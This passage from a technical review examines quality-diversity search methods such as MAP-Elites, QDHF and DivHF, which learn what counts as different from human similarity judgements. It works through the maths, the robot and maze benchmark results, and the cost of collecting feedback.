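When the designer switches axes, the program builds new cells and sorts the existing rooms into them. *Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (Alvarez, Dahlskog and colleagues, 2020) added two axes, one for how easy a room is and one for how closely its mix of enemies, treasure and walls matches the designer's, which raised the number of possible pairs of axes from 10 to 21.

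Edits steer the search as well. The program adds the designer's current room to the population and adapts the quality score to it. An edit can also move stored rooms to different cells, because a room's cell depends on its similarity to the designer's room, measured as the share of tiles that match. In a room of 13 × 7 tiles, a stored room that differs in 9 of the 91 tiles has a similarity of 0.90. If the designer then changes 20 of the matching tiles in their own room, the stored room's similarity falls to 0.68.

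Designers can use edits to express a wish that none of the suggestions meets, which they can't do by choosing among them. Both papers evaluated the rooms the algorithm produced with different pairs of axes, so they don't show whether designers made better dungeons with the algorithm.

People's own designs help only if their intuition is sound. In *EvoRobogami* (Huang, Howard and colleagues, 2022), 13 students designed legged robots for three kinds of terrain. The researchers then started MAP-Elites with either 30 random robots or a mixture of 25 of the students' best designs and 5 random ones. On flat ground, the students' designs raised the average quality of the final archive from 6.5 to 8.1. In a lopsided valley, where the students' robots did badly, the average fell from 6.5 to 5.8. Starting with 30 student designs and no random ones gave a lower average on flat ground than the mixture.

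### What people did with the suggestions

The Genetic Car Designer is one of the few such systems that researchers have tested on a large number of real users. In this browser tool, people design a simple two-dimensional car to travel as far as possible in 30 seconds. An evolutionary algorithm breeds 12 cars at a time, and users can edit them with sliders or mark them for the algorithm to test or breed from.

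Users could also open four galleries of earlier cars. Three were small MAP-Elites archives, each with 12 cells along a single axis: wheel speed, wheel size or car shape. The fourth was a control, with cars drawn at random from all those tested so far.

*From Metrics to Meaning* (Walton, Evans and colleagues, first posted in 2024) uses data collected from 808 sessions in August and September 2022. The data were anonymous, so one person may account for several sessions. The table shows how much the best car improved on the best of the initial random cars.

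| What the user did | Share of sessions | Average length | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only watched | 50% | 7 minutes | 124% |
| Used the editor only | 36% | 12 minutes | 243% |
| Also selected cars from a gallery | 14% | 28 minutes | 420% |

Walton and colleagues conclude that galleries increase engagement, which leads to better designs. But users chose whether to open a gallery, and the most engaged users may have been the most likely to open one. Longer sessions also gave the algorithm more time to improve the cars. The table doesn't isolate the effect of MAP-Elites either, because the random gallery also counted as a gallery.

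The comparison between galleries is more informative. Users who selected cars from the galleries spent about as much time in the random gallery as in each of the others, but on average they made only 9 per cent of their selections there, compared with 15 to 23 per cent in each MAP-Elites gallery. Walton and colleagues suggest that diversity was the crucial difference, but users may simply have picked cars with high scores. The tool displayed every car's score, and MAP-Elites keeps the best car in each cell, whereas the random gallery included poor ones. A gallery of the highest-scoring cars, chosen without regard to diversity, would have been a better control.

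The laboratory study removed some of these problems. Twelve engineering students started with the same cars and worked for 40 generations. They could choose from a MAP-Elites gallery and a random gallery, both with neutral labels. All nine students who selected cars from the galleries took more from the MAP-Elites one. But with session length fixed, gallery use didn't correlate with how much the students' cars improved. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the result fits the explanation that longer sessions produced the better cars in the field study.

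### What a choice reveals about taste

The students' opinions didn't always match their selections. Four preferred the MAP-Elites gallery, five preferred the random one and three were undecided. Three of the five who preferred the random gallery had selected more cars from the MAP-Elites one. One of them had deliberately picked poor cars to explore new ideas, so a program that treated every selection as a sign of liking would have inferred this student's preferences incorrectly.

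Each choice also gives little information, because the user picks from only four plans. Six choices have $4^6 = 4{,}096$ possible outcomes, exactly the number of cells in the floor-plan archive. In principle, six choices are therefore enough to identify a cell, provided that the user's taste corresponds to a place in the archive. Sfikas and colleagues gave all 12 artificial users tastes of this kind, and they note that the method works best when taste is related to the archive's axes.

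Suppose instead that a user cares only about having the kitchen next to the veranda. The archive sorts plans by compactness and right angles, so when the user picks a plan with a well-placed kitchen, the program moves the window to plans with similar compactness and angles, whose kitchens may be anywhere. If two plans fall in the same cell, the program keeps the one with the more accurate room sizes, so it may discard a plan with the kitchen in the right place before the user can choose it.

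A penalty like the one Hagg and colleagues use could help the plan with the better kitchen be the one kept in its cell, if the program can detect the difference from the parameters. But the archive would still hold only one plan per combination of compactness and angles, and users could not ask for variety in kitchens. A menu of axes has the same limit unless it includes one for kitchens. Sfikas and colleagues propose, as future work, a model of the user that would adapt the axes themselves.

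## How can a program learn from people what counts as different?

A menu of axes helps only if somebody has written a formula for each axis, and nobody has such formulas for pictures or stories. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives strategy games such as StarCraft as another example, because even experts struggle to quantify how two styles of play differ.

Even for a single robot, the right descriptor depends on the purpose. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (Grillotti and Cully, 2022) describes two that researchers use for a six-legged robot. The share of time each leg spends on the ground gives an archive of different gaits, so a robot with a damaged leg can switch to another gait. The robot's position after three seconds gives an archive of different directions, which is useful for navigation.

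A hand-written descriptor also restricts what the archive keeps. Suppose a robot pushes an object and the descriptor is the object's final position. A straight push and a long detour to the same spot then fall in the same cell, and the program discards one of them. Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, use this kind of case to argue for descriptors that a program learns by itself.

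### Axes from the data alone

Their method, AURORA, starts from raw sensor data, such as camera pictures or the full path of an object. A model called an encoder compresses the data into a few numbers, which serve as the descriptor. The encoder can be an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to squeeze data into a few numbers and rebuild the original from them. It can also be principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. The program alternates between two phases:

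1. In the search phase, it alters stored solutions, runs the new ones, encodes their sensor data and decides which to keep.
2. In the encoder phase, it trains the encoder on the data from every solution in the archive, then recomputes all their descriptors.

The archive changes fastest early on, so the gaps between encoder phases grow over time, for example with phases at iterations 10, 30, 60, 100 and 150.

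PCA uses no human feedback, so its axes reflect whatever varies most in the data. Suppose an archive holds pictures of dogs, each described by the dog's size and the brightness of the background. If brightness has a variance of 9, size has a variance of 1 and the two are unrelated, PCA with one axis will keep only brightness, which accounts for 90 per cent of the total variance. A user who wanted dogs of different sizes would instead get dogs of similar size against backgrounds of different brightness.

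Grillotti and Cully's 2022 method, RUDA, addresses this problem by rescaling the distances between solutions. The program regularly uses the archive to solve a task, such as walking to a target, and records which solutions it used. It then gives every solution a relevance, equal to one divided by its average distance from the nearest recorded solutions. A solution at an average distance of 0.5 has a relevance of 2, so the program doubles its distance from every other solution. The solution then counts as more novel and is easier to admit, so the archive fills with behaviours close to the useful ones. However, RUDA needs a task that a program can carry out, and a collection of pictures may not have one.

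In robotics, axes learned from the data alone often work well. Grillotti and Cully found that AURORA performed about as well as hand-written descriptors on three simulated tasks. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) likewise reports only a very small loss of performance. This is probably because a robot's sensor data mostly record where things are and how they move, which is also what hand-written descriptors usually measure. There is less reason to expect such a match for pictures and stories. Even *AutoQD* (2025), which presents a newer automatic method, uses expert-defined behaviour for one of its three main measures of success.

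### From similarity judgements to a map

Quality Diversity through Human Feedback (QDHF), the method of Ding and colleagues, also compresses data into a few numbers, but it trains the compression on similarity judgements. It works in four steps:

1. A feature extractor turns each solution into a list of numbers. For pictures this is CLIP, a neural network that matches images with text, and the list has 512 numbers. For a robot arm with ten joints, a simple formula turns the joint angles into 20 numbers.
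2. A linear projection turns the list into two numbers, each a weighted sum of the features. These are the solution's coordinates on a map, which the archive divides into cells.
3. A judge looks at three solutions, A, B and C, and says whether B or C is more like A.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that distances on the map agree with the answer.

The judgements train only the weights in step 2, of which there are 40 for the arm and 1,024 for pictures. This keeps the number of judgements needed manageable, but the map can show only differences that the feature extractor records. If two pictures have the same 512 numbers, the map puts them at the same point, however often people call them different.

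Step 4 uses a formula called the triplet loss, which measures how badly the map disagrees with an answer. If the judge chose B, the loss is

$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; m + D(A,B) - D(A,C)\bigr)$$

Here $D$ is the distance on the map, and B should be closer to A than C is by a margin $m$. Suppose the margin is 0.5, and B is at distance 3 from A while C is at distance 1. The map has the order wrong, and the loss is $0.5 + 3 - 1 = 2.5$. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, which brings B closer to A and moves C farther away.

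| Distance from A to B | Distance from A to C | Loss | Agreement with the answer "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 | Wrong order |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | Right order, but by less than the margin |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Right order by more than the margin |

Without the margin, the program could reduce every loss to zero by putting all solutions on the same point. A margin of 0.5 would give such a map a loss of 0.5 for every judgement.

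If two judges give opposite answers about the same three pictures, their answers largely cancel out. For any map on which the two distances differ by less than the margin, the two losses always add up to $2m$, so the two answers together give no reason to change the map. If one judge compares dogs by breed and the other by colour, each has a consistent idea of difference, but the other's answers obscure it. Wang and colleagues list such differences between people as a problem for future work.

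The triplet loss depends only on distances, so rotating the whole map does not change it. In a maze test where the correct descriptor was the robot's final position, QDHF learned a rotated version of the maze. The two axes therefore need not correspond to anything a person would name, such as size or colour. Rotation also affects the archive, because the edges of the cells run along the axes. Two solutions that share a cell before rotation may be in different cells after it, although the judgements fit both maps equally well.

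### Relearning the axes during the search

The first solutions in a search are random and mostly poor, so judgements about them may be little help in telling apart the better solutions that come later. QDHF therefore collects judgements four times, at the first iteration and after 10, 25 and 50 per cent of the run, gathering a quarter of the total each time. In the robot-arm test, which had 1,000 judgements and 1,000 iterations, it collected 250 judgements at each of iterations 1, 100, 250 and 500.

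At each update, the program picks solutions from the archive for the judge to assess. It then adjusts the projection to fit both the old and new judgements, so that it keeps the distinctions it has already learned. Finally, it recomputes the descriptors and starts a new archive with the current solutions.

Ding and colleagues compared QDHF with a simpler version, QDHF-Base, which collects all its judgements before the search, on randomly generated solutions. It trains the projection once and then runs MAP-Elites on fixed axes, much as developers often train a reward model and then optimise against it. On the robot arm, QDHF did clearly better than QDHF-Base with the same number of judgements, which supports collecting new judgements as the solutions improve.

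An update can move stored solutions into different cells. Suppose the archive of dog pictures has one axis from 0 to 10, divided into four equal cells. The axis first measures the brightness of the background, but an update changes it to measure the size of the dog.

| Picture | Quality | Brightness | Cell before | Size of dog | Cell after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
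| R | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| S | 7 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

P and Q were in different cells, but both show small dogs, so they now compete for one cell. Q wins and the program discards P. The QD score falls from 26 to 21 and coverage falls from 100 to 75 per cent, although no picture has become worse. Scores measured on learned axes therefore can't be compared before and after an update. For their robot tests, Ding and colleagues also sorted the solutions into a separate archive, using the fixed, hand-written descriptor that the benchmark treats as correct.

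The second cell is now empty, and the program may already have discarded a picture that belonged there. Suppose it had earlier found a picture T with quality 7, brightness 3 and a dog of size 4. Under the old axis, T and Q were both in the second cell, and the program kept Q. Under the new axis, T would be the only picture in that cell, but the program has to find such a picture again unless it keeps a record of what it discards.

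The old axes also influence which questions the judge gets. An archive sorted by brightness isn't designed to keep dogs of different sizes, so the judge may see few examples that differ in size, and the program may be slow to learn that people care about it. Some variety in size will usually survive by chance, since pictures that differ in brightness can also differ in size, and later updates can then correct the map. But QDHF doesn't update the map in the second half of the run, so any new kind of solution that appears then is placed on a map learned without examples of it.

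### Archives without a grid

A fixed grid needs limits for each axis, but a learned axis has no natural limits. Retraining can also change where solutions fall on the axes, so that those that once filled the grid end up in a few cells or outside it. To handle this, QDHF starts a new archive after every update, while other methods don't use cells.

AURORA admits a solution if its distance from the nearest stored solution is above a threshold. A closer solution can still replace the stored one if it does better on quality and novelty. The right threshold changes with the encoder, so one version of AURORA automatically raises it when the archive holds more solutions than planned and lowers it when the archive holds fewer.

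Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Dominated Novelty Search*, remove the threshold as well. Their program compares each solution only with those of higher quality, and scores it by its average distance from the $k$ nearest of them:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in K_i} \lVert d_i - d_j \rVert$$

Here $d_i$ is the descriptor of solution $i$, and $K_i$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours among the better solutions. The best solution has no better neighbours, so it gets an infinite score. The program keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring solutions. A solution can therefore survive by being good or by being different from all the better ones. The table applies the method to the four dog pictures with $k = 1$.

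| Picture | Quality | Score on the brightness axis | Score on the size axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 8 | infinite | infinite |
| S | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| R | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| P | 5 | 3 | 1 |

If the program has room for only three pictures, it drops R under the brightness axis and P under the size axis. If it has room for four, it keeps them all, whereas the grid lost P as soon as the axis changed. Doubling every distance on the map would double every finite score and leave the ranking unchanged, so the overall scale of a learned map doesn't matter, although the relative scale of its axes does.

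Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested the method in a maze with AURORA's learned descriptors. Over ten runs, it had a higher QD score and coverage than the two other methods they tried there, neither of which needs a grid fixed in advance. With hand-written descriptors, it beat MAP-Elites on a walking robot and on a four-legged robot among obstacles, where some cells were impossible to reach. It did about as well as MAP-Elites on the four-legged robot without obstacles, where the grid fitted the task. They did not test it with similarity judgements, but the maze test suggests it can work with axes that change during the run.

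In *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) replace cells with a score that fades with distance. They compare each solution to a lamp whose brightness is its quality. Each point on the map takes the light of whichever lamp is brightest there, and the total light over the whole map measures the collection. This total is hard to compute, so their algorithm, SQUAD, maximises an approximation:

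$$\sum_{i} f_i \;-\; \sum_{i<j} \sqrt{f_i f_j}\; e^{-\lVert b_i - b_j\rVert^2/\gamma^2}$$

The first term adds up the qualities $f_i$. The second subtracts a penalty for each pair of solutions. The penalty is largest when their descriptors $b_i$ and $b_j$ coincide, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly it shrinks with distance. For two solutions with qualities 4 and 9, the total is 13 if they are far apart. If they are at distance $\gamma$, the penalty is $6/e$, or about 2.2, and the total is 10.8. If they coincide, the penalty is 6 and the total is 7, less than the 9 that the better solution would score alone. Adding a solution never lowers the exact measure, so this drop comes from the approximation.

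SQUAD uses gradients, which indicate how to change a solution to raise the total. Both quality and descriptor must therefore change smoothly with the solution. QDHF's projection and CLIP meet this condition, but many simulators do not. SQUAD also needs a suitable $\gamma$. If an update doubled all distances on a learned map, $\gamma$ would have to double too. The square root rules out negative qualities, so a user with a reward model would first have to choose a zero point for it.

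SQUAD's main advantage is with many axes. On a mathematical test problem, rival methods with 10,000 cells did slightly better with four axes. SQUAD scored highest with sixteen, although its lead in QD score over the closest rival was not statistically significant. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that spreads many target points, for example 10,000, over the map and looks for a small set of solutions in which every target has a good solution nearby. Users can give more weight to targets in the regions they care more about.

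Judgements can also directly determine what enters an archive. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which evolves recommendations, a language model compares each candidate with its nearest neighbours and judges whether it is new. The archive kept growing throughout the run, but the average distance between entries changed little after about the first 100 evaluations. The paper suggests this was probably because new entries were distinct ideas within the region the archive already covered. A distance threshold might have rejected many of them.

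### Asking for the most similar and the most different pair

Wang and colleagues developed Diversity from Human Feedback (DivHF) independently of QDHF and posted it eight days earlier, in October 2023. A person again sees three solutions, but picks the two that are most alike and the two that differ most. This ranks all three pairs by similarity, because the remaining pair must be in the middle. There are six possible rankings, so an answer can carry up to 2.6 bits of information, compared with one bit for QDHF's choice between B and C.

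DivHF doesn't use all of this information. It trains only on the comparison between the most similar pair and the most different pair, since these are the easiest for people to identify. Any two pairs out of three share one solution. If we call that solution A, its most similar partner B and its most different partner C, the model predicts the person's answer with the probability

$$P = \frac{e^{\lambda s(A,B)}}{e^{\lambda s(A,B)} + e^{\lambda s(A,C)}}$$

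Here $s$ is the similarity of two descriptors, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the probability depends on the difference between similarities. This is the Bradley-Terry formula (a softmax) that reward models use, with similarity in place of reward. If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.2, the probability is $1/(1 + e^{-3})$, or about 95 per cent, with $\lambda = 5$. With $\lambda = 1$, it is about 65 per cent.

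Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the sum of $-\ln P$ over all answers, where $P$ is the probability the model assigned to the answer the person gave. An answer with a probability of 95 per cent adds about 0.05 to the loss. If the person had given the opposite answer, with a probability of 5 per cent, it would have added about 3. Confident mistakes therefore influence the next adjustment most.

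Wang and colleagues compared this with a triplet loss that uses similarities instead of distances. The table shows both losses, with a margin of 0.5 and $\lambda = 5$. The lead is the similarity of the pair the person called most alike minus the similarity of the pair they called most different.

| Lead | Triplet loss | Softmax loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 2.58 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.08 |
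| 1.0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Once the lead reaches the margin, an answer adds nothing to the triplet loss. The softmax loss keeps falling as the lead grows, but by less and less. When Wang and colleagues changed only the loss, the softmax version predicted unseen answers better on all four of their simulated robots, though on one the difference was tiny. They attribute this to optimising a proportion instead of a difference. But dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $e^{\lambda s(A,B)}$ shows that $P$ also depends only on the difference between the two similarities. The smoother shape of the softmax loss is a more plausible explanation.

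The experiments used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two descriptors but ignores their lengths. Training therefore treats the descriptors (1, 1) and (3, 3) as identical, although MAP-Elites may put them in different cells. The human judgements don't determine how far a solution's descriptor should be from the origin. A similarity measure based on ordinary distance would avoid this mismatch, and DivHF allows any similarity measure.

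DivHF also used a larger model and more answers than QDHF. Its neural network processes a robot's whole movement step by step, and was trained on 25,000 sets of three movements, all collected before the search. At ten seconds per answer, one person would need about 69 hours to judge these sets, compared with less than three hours for the 1,000 judgements in QDHF's arm test. In both cases, a formula gave the answers instead of a person. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of questions is a limitation.

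### How many dimensions does a map need?

Models of image similarity often describe each picture with hundreds of numbers, whereas QDHF uses two. Ding and colleagues justify this with the information bottleneck, a principle from information theory. It holds that a good summary $Z$ of some data $X$ should keep what helps to predict an outcome $Y$ and drop the rest. Formally, it minimises

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

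Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to prediction. In QDHF, $X$ is the solution, $Z$ is its position on the map and $Y$ is the similarity judgement. Ding and colleagues argue that because $Z$ has only two dimensions, it can hold limited information, so training has to favour the features that best predict the judgements.

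This is how QDHF can avoid AURORA's problem with the dog pictures. If judges compare dogs by size, brightness doesn't help to predict their answers, however much it varies. A map limited to a few numbers and trained to predict those answers should therefore record size. This result depends largely on the judgements. AURORA can also compress data to two numbers, but it may still keep brightness because its encoder learns to preserve the data, not to predict judgements.

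QDHF limits information mainly through its grid. Knowing which cell a solution is in gives at most 11.3 bits in the arm and maze tests, which use 2,500 cells, and at most 8.6 bits in the image test, which uses 400. A small number of dimensions doesn't by itself limit information, since a single number with enough decimal places can encode a whole picture, and QDHF's training formula has no term that penalises extra information.

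The principle also doesn't establish that two dimensions are enough, and nobody knows in advance how many dimensions pictures need. If people judge dogs by size, colour and pose, and the three vary independently, a flat map has to leave something out or mix them together. A flat map can also place at most three pictures at equal distances from one another. The robot tests don't reveal this problem because their reference descriptors were positions in a plane, so two dimensions were enough by design.

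Ding and colleagues report that QDHF's QD score on the arm task rose with its accuracy in predicting judgements. This supports learning the judgements well, but showing whether two dimensions is a good choice would require testing other numbers. Wang and colleagues did this with DivHF and found that doubling the number of dimensions could improve accuracy. They warn that too many dimensions would make the map hard for people to understand and for the algorithm to search.

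The practical case for two dimensions is stronger than the theoretical one, because a grid with 50 intervals per axis has 2,500 cells in two dimensions and 6.25 million in four. Archives without a grid are less constrained by the number of dimensions, so a developer could try several maps and choose the one with the fewest dimensions that still accurately predicts judgements it wasn't trained on.

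## Do the learned axes match the ones people had in mind?

Researchers can check a learned map directly only where they already know the right answer, so they use simulated robots with a hand-written descriptor, the reference descriptor, and test how closely a learned one reproduces it. In the main tests of QDHF and DivHF, a program answered the similarity questions in place of people. It computed the reference descriptors of the three solutions in each question and answered according to the distances between them. These tests show whether a method can recover a descriptor from perfectly consistent answers, but not whether people would give such answers.

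### The robot arm

Ding and colleagues first tested QDHF on a flat robot arm with ten joints. The reference descriptor was the position of the arm's tip, and a solution scored higher the more similar its joint angles were. They ran each method 20 times, and each run generated 100,000 solutions and used 1,000 judgements.

Ding and colleagues sorted each method's solutions into the cells of a reference archive twice, once with every solution generated during the run and once with only those in the final archive. They explain that the first count measures how well the search explored, and the second how well the learned descriptor agrees with the reference. The table gives the QD score on a scale from 0 to 100, with the spread between runs.

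| Method | All solutions found | Final archive |
|---|---|---|
| Reference descriptor | 74.8 ± 0.2 | 74.8 ± 0.2 |
| QDHF | 72.5 ± 0.9 | 56.4 ± 0.9 |
| QDHF-Base (all judgements before the search) | 54.5 ± 4.3 | 31.8 ± 4.5 |
| Best AURORA version (no judgements) | 53.0 ± 9.4 | 18.3 ± 3.4 |

Ding and colleagues' claim that QDHF matches search with hand-written descriptors is nearly true over all solutions, where the gap is 2.3 points. In the final archive, QDHF scored a quarter less than search with hand-written descriptors, but still far more than the other two methods.

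The counts differ because two arms that reach different reference cells may share a cell on the learned map. Both count towards the solutions found, but only one stays in the final archive.

Even a perfect map can lose solutions in this way if its cells have different borders. Suppose the learned cells are the same size as the reference cells but shifted by half a cell along both axes. Each reference cell then overlaps a quarter of each of four learned cells. If every learned cell holds one elite at a random point, the chance that the reference cell gets none of the four is

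$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^4 \approx 0.32$$

The chance averages about 25 per cent over all possible shifts. QDHF's coverage fell by 23 per cent, from 77.3 per cent over all solutions to 59.9 per cent in the final archive. Misaligned borders alone could explain that drop, so QDHF's map of the arm may be better than its final score suggests. They can't explain the 46 per cent drop for QDHF-Base or the 70 per cent drop for the AURORA version that found the most.

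The final archive is still the better guide to what a user would get, because recovering the discarded solutions requires sorting them by the reference descriptor, and a user who had that descriptor wouldn't need a learned one.

The arm is also an easy case for QDHF. QDHF starts from 20 numbers, the sine and cosine of the running total of the joint angles at each of the ten joints. The tip's horizontal position is a weighted sum of the cosines, and its vertical position is the same weighted sum of the sines, so QDHF's linear projection can reproduce the reference descriptor exactly. Nobody knows whether a linear projection of CLIP's features can do the same for people's idea of how pictures differ. AURORA received the same 20 numbers, though, so the comparison still shows that the judgements helped QDHF find the right weights.

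### The maze

In the second test, small neural networks steered a robot through a maze, and the reference descriptor was the robot's final position. Ding and colleagues used 200 judgements per run and 10 runs per method.

| Method | QD score, all solutions | QD score, final archive | Coverage, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference descriptor | 42.7 ± 2.7 | 42.7 ± 2.7 | 52.6% ± 7.0 |
| QDHF | 42.0 ± 1.7 | 22.5 ± 1.3 | 27.2% ± 3.0 |
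| QDHF-Base | 35.6 ± 0.6 | 23.7 ± 0.9 | 24.4% ± 1.1 |
| Best AURORA version | 40.0 ± 2.1 | 22.9 ± 0.6 | 23.7% ± 0.7 |

QDHF again found about as much as the search with the reference descriptor, and here the difference is well within the spread. But its final archive scored just over half as much as the reference archive, and slightly less than the QDHF-Base and AURORA archives.

Ding and colleagues conclude that QDHF surpasses both of these methods in the maze. That holds for the solutions found and for coverage, but not for the QD score of the final archive. If the spreads are standard deviations, QDHF's 2.0-point lead over AURORA in the first column is about 2.3 times its standard error. QDHF-Base's 1.2-point lead over QDHF in the second column is about 2.4 times its standard error, so the evidence for the two leads is about equally strong.

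QDHF's final archive filled more cells than QDHF-Base's but had a lower total QD score because its average quality was lower. Dividing the QD score by coverage gives about 0.83 per filled cell for QDHF and 0.97 for QDHF-Base. The reference archive averaged 0.81, so the positions that only the better searches reached probably score lower whichever method finds them.

In the maze, coverage fell by 47 per cent between QDHF's two counts, about twice as much as on the arm, so misaligned borders are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A shortage of judgements is another plausible explanation. The features were the robot's coordinates at each of 250 time steps, so the map had about 1,000 weights to learn from 200 judgements. On the arm, it had 40 weights to learn from 1,000 judgements. The correct map of the maze uses only the final pair of coordinates, but a robot's position shortly before the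 end is usually close to its final position, so a few judgements may not be enough to learn which one matters.

### When some answers are wrong

People make mistakes, so Ding and colleagues repeated the arm test after reversing a random share of the program's answers.

| Share of answers reversed | QD score, all solutions | QD score, final archive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 ± 0.9 | 56.4 ± 0.9 |
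| 5% | 72.4 ± 0.8 | 55.6 ± 0.7 |
| 10% | 68.3 ± 4.7 | 44.5 ± 11.5 |
| 20% | 62.6 ± 5.1 | 35.4 ± 10.1 |

Reversing 5 per cent did almost no harm. Reversing 10 per cent lowered the final archive's score by about a fifth and widened the spread between runs from 0.9 to 11.5, so a single run could produce a good archive or a poor one.

Ding and colleagues point out that QDHF with 20 per cent of answers reversed still beat QDHF-Base with perfect answers. Over all solutions the lead is clear, at 62.6 against 54.5. In the final archive the two are hard to tell apart, because QDHF's range of 25.3 to 45.5 contains QDHF-Base's range of 27.3 to 36.3. The comparison also puts QDHF at a disadvantage, because only its answers contained errors. QDHF remained well ahead of AURORA on both measures.

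Random reversals are only a rough model of human error. People are most likely to err when the two distances are almost equal, and these errors distort the map less than obvious mistakes would. But if everyone in a group attends to the wrong feature, their errors will share the same bias, and collecting more answers from that group would not correct it.

### Four walking robots

Wang and colleagues tested DivHF on four simulated walking robots called HalfCheetah, Walker2D, Ant and Humanoid. The reference descriptor was the share of time each foot spent on the ground. A program again gave the answers for 25,000 sets of three movements.

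This test is harder than the arm or the maze because the model has to work out from a whole movement when each foot touched the ground. Wang and colleagues measured how often the model correctly ranked all three pairs in a set by similarity, using sets it had not trained on. Picking one of the six possible rankings at random would be correct about 17 per cent of the time. The table compares DivHF with the same network trained using QDHF's loss, and with an autoencoder that used no judgements.

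| Robot | Autoencoder | QDHF's loss | DivHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17% | 36% | 56% |
| Walker2D | 25% | 56% | 66% |
| Ant | 37% | 61% | 72% |
| Humanoid | 25% | 31% | 31% |

The human judgements helped, since the autoencoder did no better than guessing on HalfCheetah. But even after 25,000 judgements, DivHF got the full ranking wrong more than a quarter of the time on the robot where it did best, and more than two thirds of the time on Humanoid.

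The gap is larger in QD score. Wang and colleagues sorted the solutions into an archive based on the reference descriptor, as Ding and colleagues had done. Searching with the reference descriptor gave, on average, 2.475 times DivHF's score. DivHF reached about half the reference score on Walker2D and Humanoid, and about a third on HalfCheetah and Ant.

This is the closest thing to an outside test of QDHF, but it tests only QDHF's loss, not the staged collection of judgements that helped so much on the arm. With QDHF's loss, the QD score averaged 88 per cent of DivHF's. It was higher than DivHF's on Walker2D but much lower on Humanoid, where it was also below the autoencoder's.

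Wang and colleagues say that more accurate descriptors generally lead to higher QD scores, but HalfCheetah is an exception. There, a version of DivHF with a simpler network and loss ranked 35 per cent of the sets correctly, against 56 per cent for the full version. Yet the simpler version had a QD score of about 1.37 million, against 0.85 million for the full one.

More accurate descriptors tended to have higher QD scores on some robots but not on others. Wang and colleagues tested six learned descriptors on each robot. The rank correlation between accuracy and QD score was about 0.9 on Ant, 0.7 on Walker2D, 0.6 on Humanoid and 0.1 on HalfCheetah, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

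One possible reason is that the QD score also depends on how good the solutions are. A descriptor that is inaccurate about the feet may happen to separate robots in a way that helps the search find faster ones, much as a maze robot's position helps the search find the exit. Another possible reason is that the accuracy test used movements collected before the search, so its results may not apply well to the better robots found later. The difference on HalfCheetah could also partly be chance, since these networks trained erratically and their accuracy sometimes jumped.

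This weakens Ding and colleagues' suggestion to use accuracy on unseen judgements to estimate whether a search has enough feedback. On the arm, when they gave one method more judgements, its accuracy and QD score rose together. But the results on the walking robots show that accuracy is less reliable for choosing between methods.

### When people answer

In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked real people similar questions, but used the answers to learn preferences rather than to run a quality-diversity search. Ten people each answered 100 questions. For each question, they watched three movements of a simulated robot arm carrying a mug and picked the two most alike. The researchers intended two features to matter, the arm's distance from the table and its distance from a laptop.

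The researchers trained one shared model on all 1,000 answers and tested how well a simple formula could recover the two features from its output. The model's output predicted the features about twice as well as the output of a network with random weights. It also helped predict which movements a person would prefer, even when that person's similarity answers had been left out of the training. Both effects were statistically significant but much smaller than in simulation.

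Participants reported that the flat picture could be misleading, since two movements might look alike from one angle and different from another. Some also struggled when one pair matched in distance from the table and another matched in distance from the laptop. A program with a reference descriptor weighs the two distances by a fixed rule, but a person may weigh them differently from one question to the next.

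Even this study made the task easier than it would be in practice. Bobu and colleagues told the participants beforehand which two features mattered, and they acknowledge that this almost engineered the participants' idea of similarity. Most participants also had a technical background. The study therefore supports the claim that people can communicate features they have been told about, but it provides less evidence that a program can discover what people would care about without being told.

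### What the answers would cost

In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) measured how long people take to answer a comparable question. Their 25 participants designed signals for a small household robot and took 27 seconds on average to choose a favourite from three videos, sounds or head movements. For the robot tests, the table uses this time instead of the ten seconds assumed earlier, with an example pay rate of 15 dollars an hour.

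| Test | Judgements per map | Working time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze (QDHF) | 200 | 1.5 hours | $23 |
| Robot arm (QDHF) | 1,000 | 7.5 hours | $113 |
| Walking robots (DivHF) | 25,000 | 188 hours | $2,813 |

Online workers can cost much less. Ding and colleagues paid one cent per evaluation in a study of generated images, so 1,000 judgements would cost 10 dollars at that rate. However, at 27 seconds per evaluation, this pays only 1.33 dollars an hour.

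Correcting mistakes adds to the work. If each person is wrong 20 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote of three people is wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and a vote of five about 6 per cent. Five people per question would bring errors down to roughly the level that did almost no harm in the arm test, but that test would then take 38 hours of work. Because QDHF's questions come in four rounds, people also have to be available while the search is running.

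The number of answers needed depends strongly on the task. In simulations with four features, Bobu and colleagues found that 100 answers were enough in a small grid world with 19 input numbers. For a robot arm with 2,037 input numbers, the method did no better than random weights with 100 answers, and did better only with 500 or 1,000. Wang and colleagues also tried 10,000 and 50,000 answers and warn that too few can lead to poor performance.

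### Asking fewer questions

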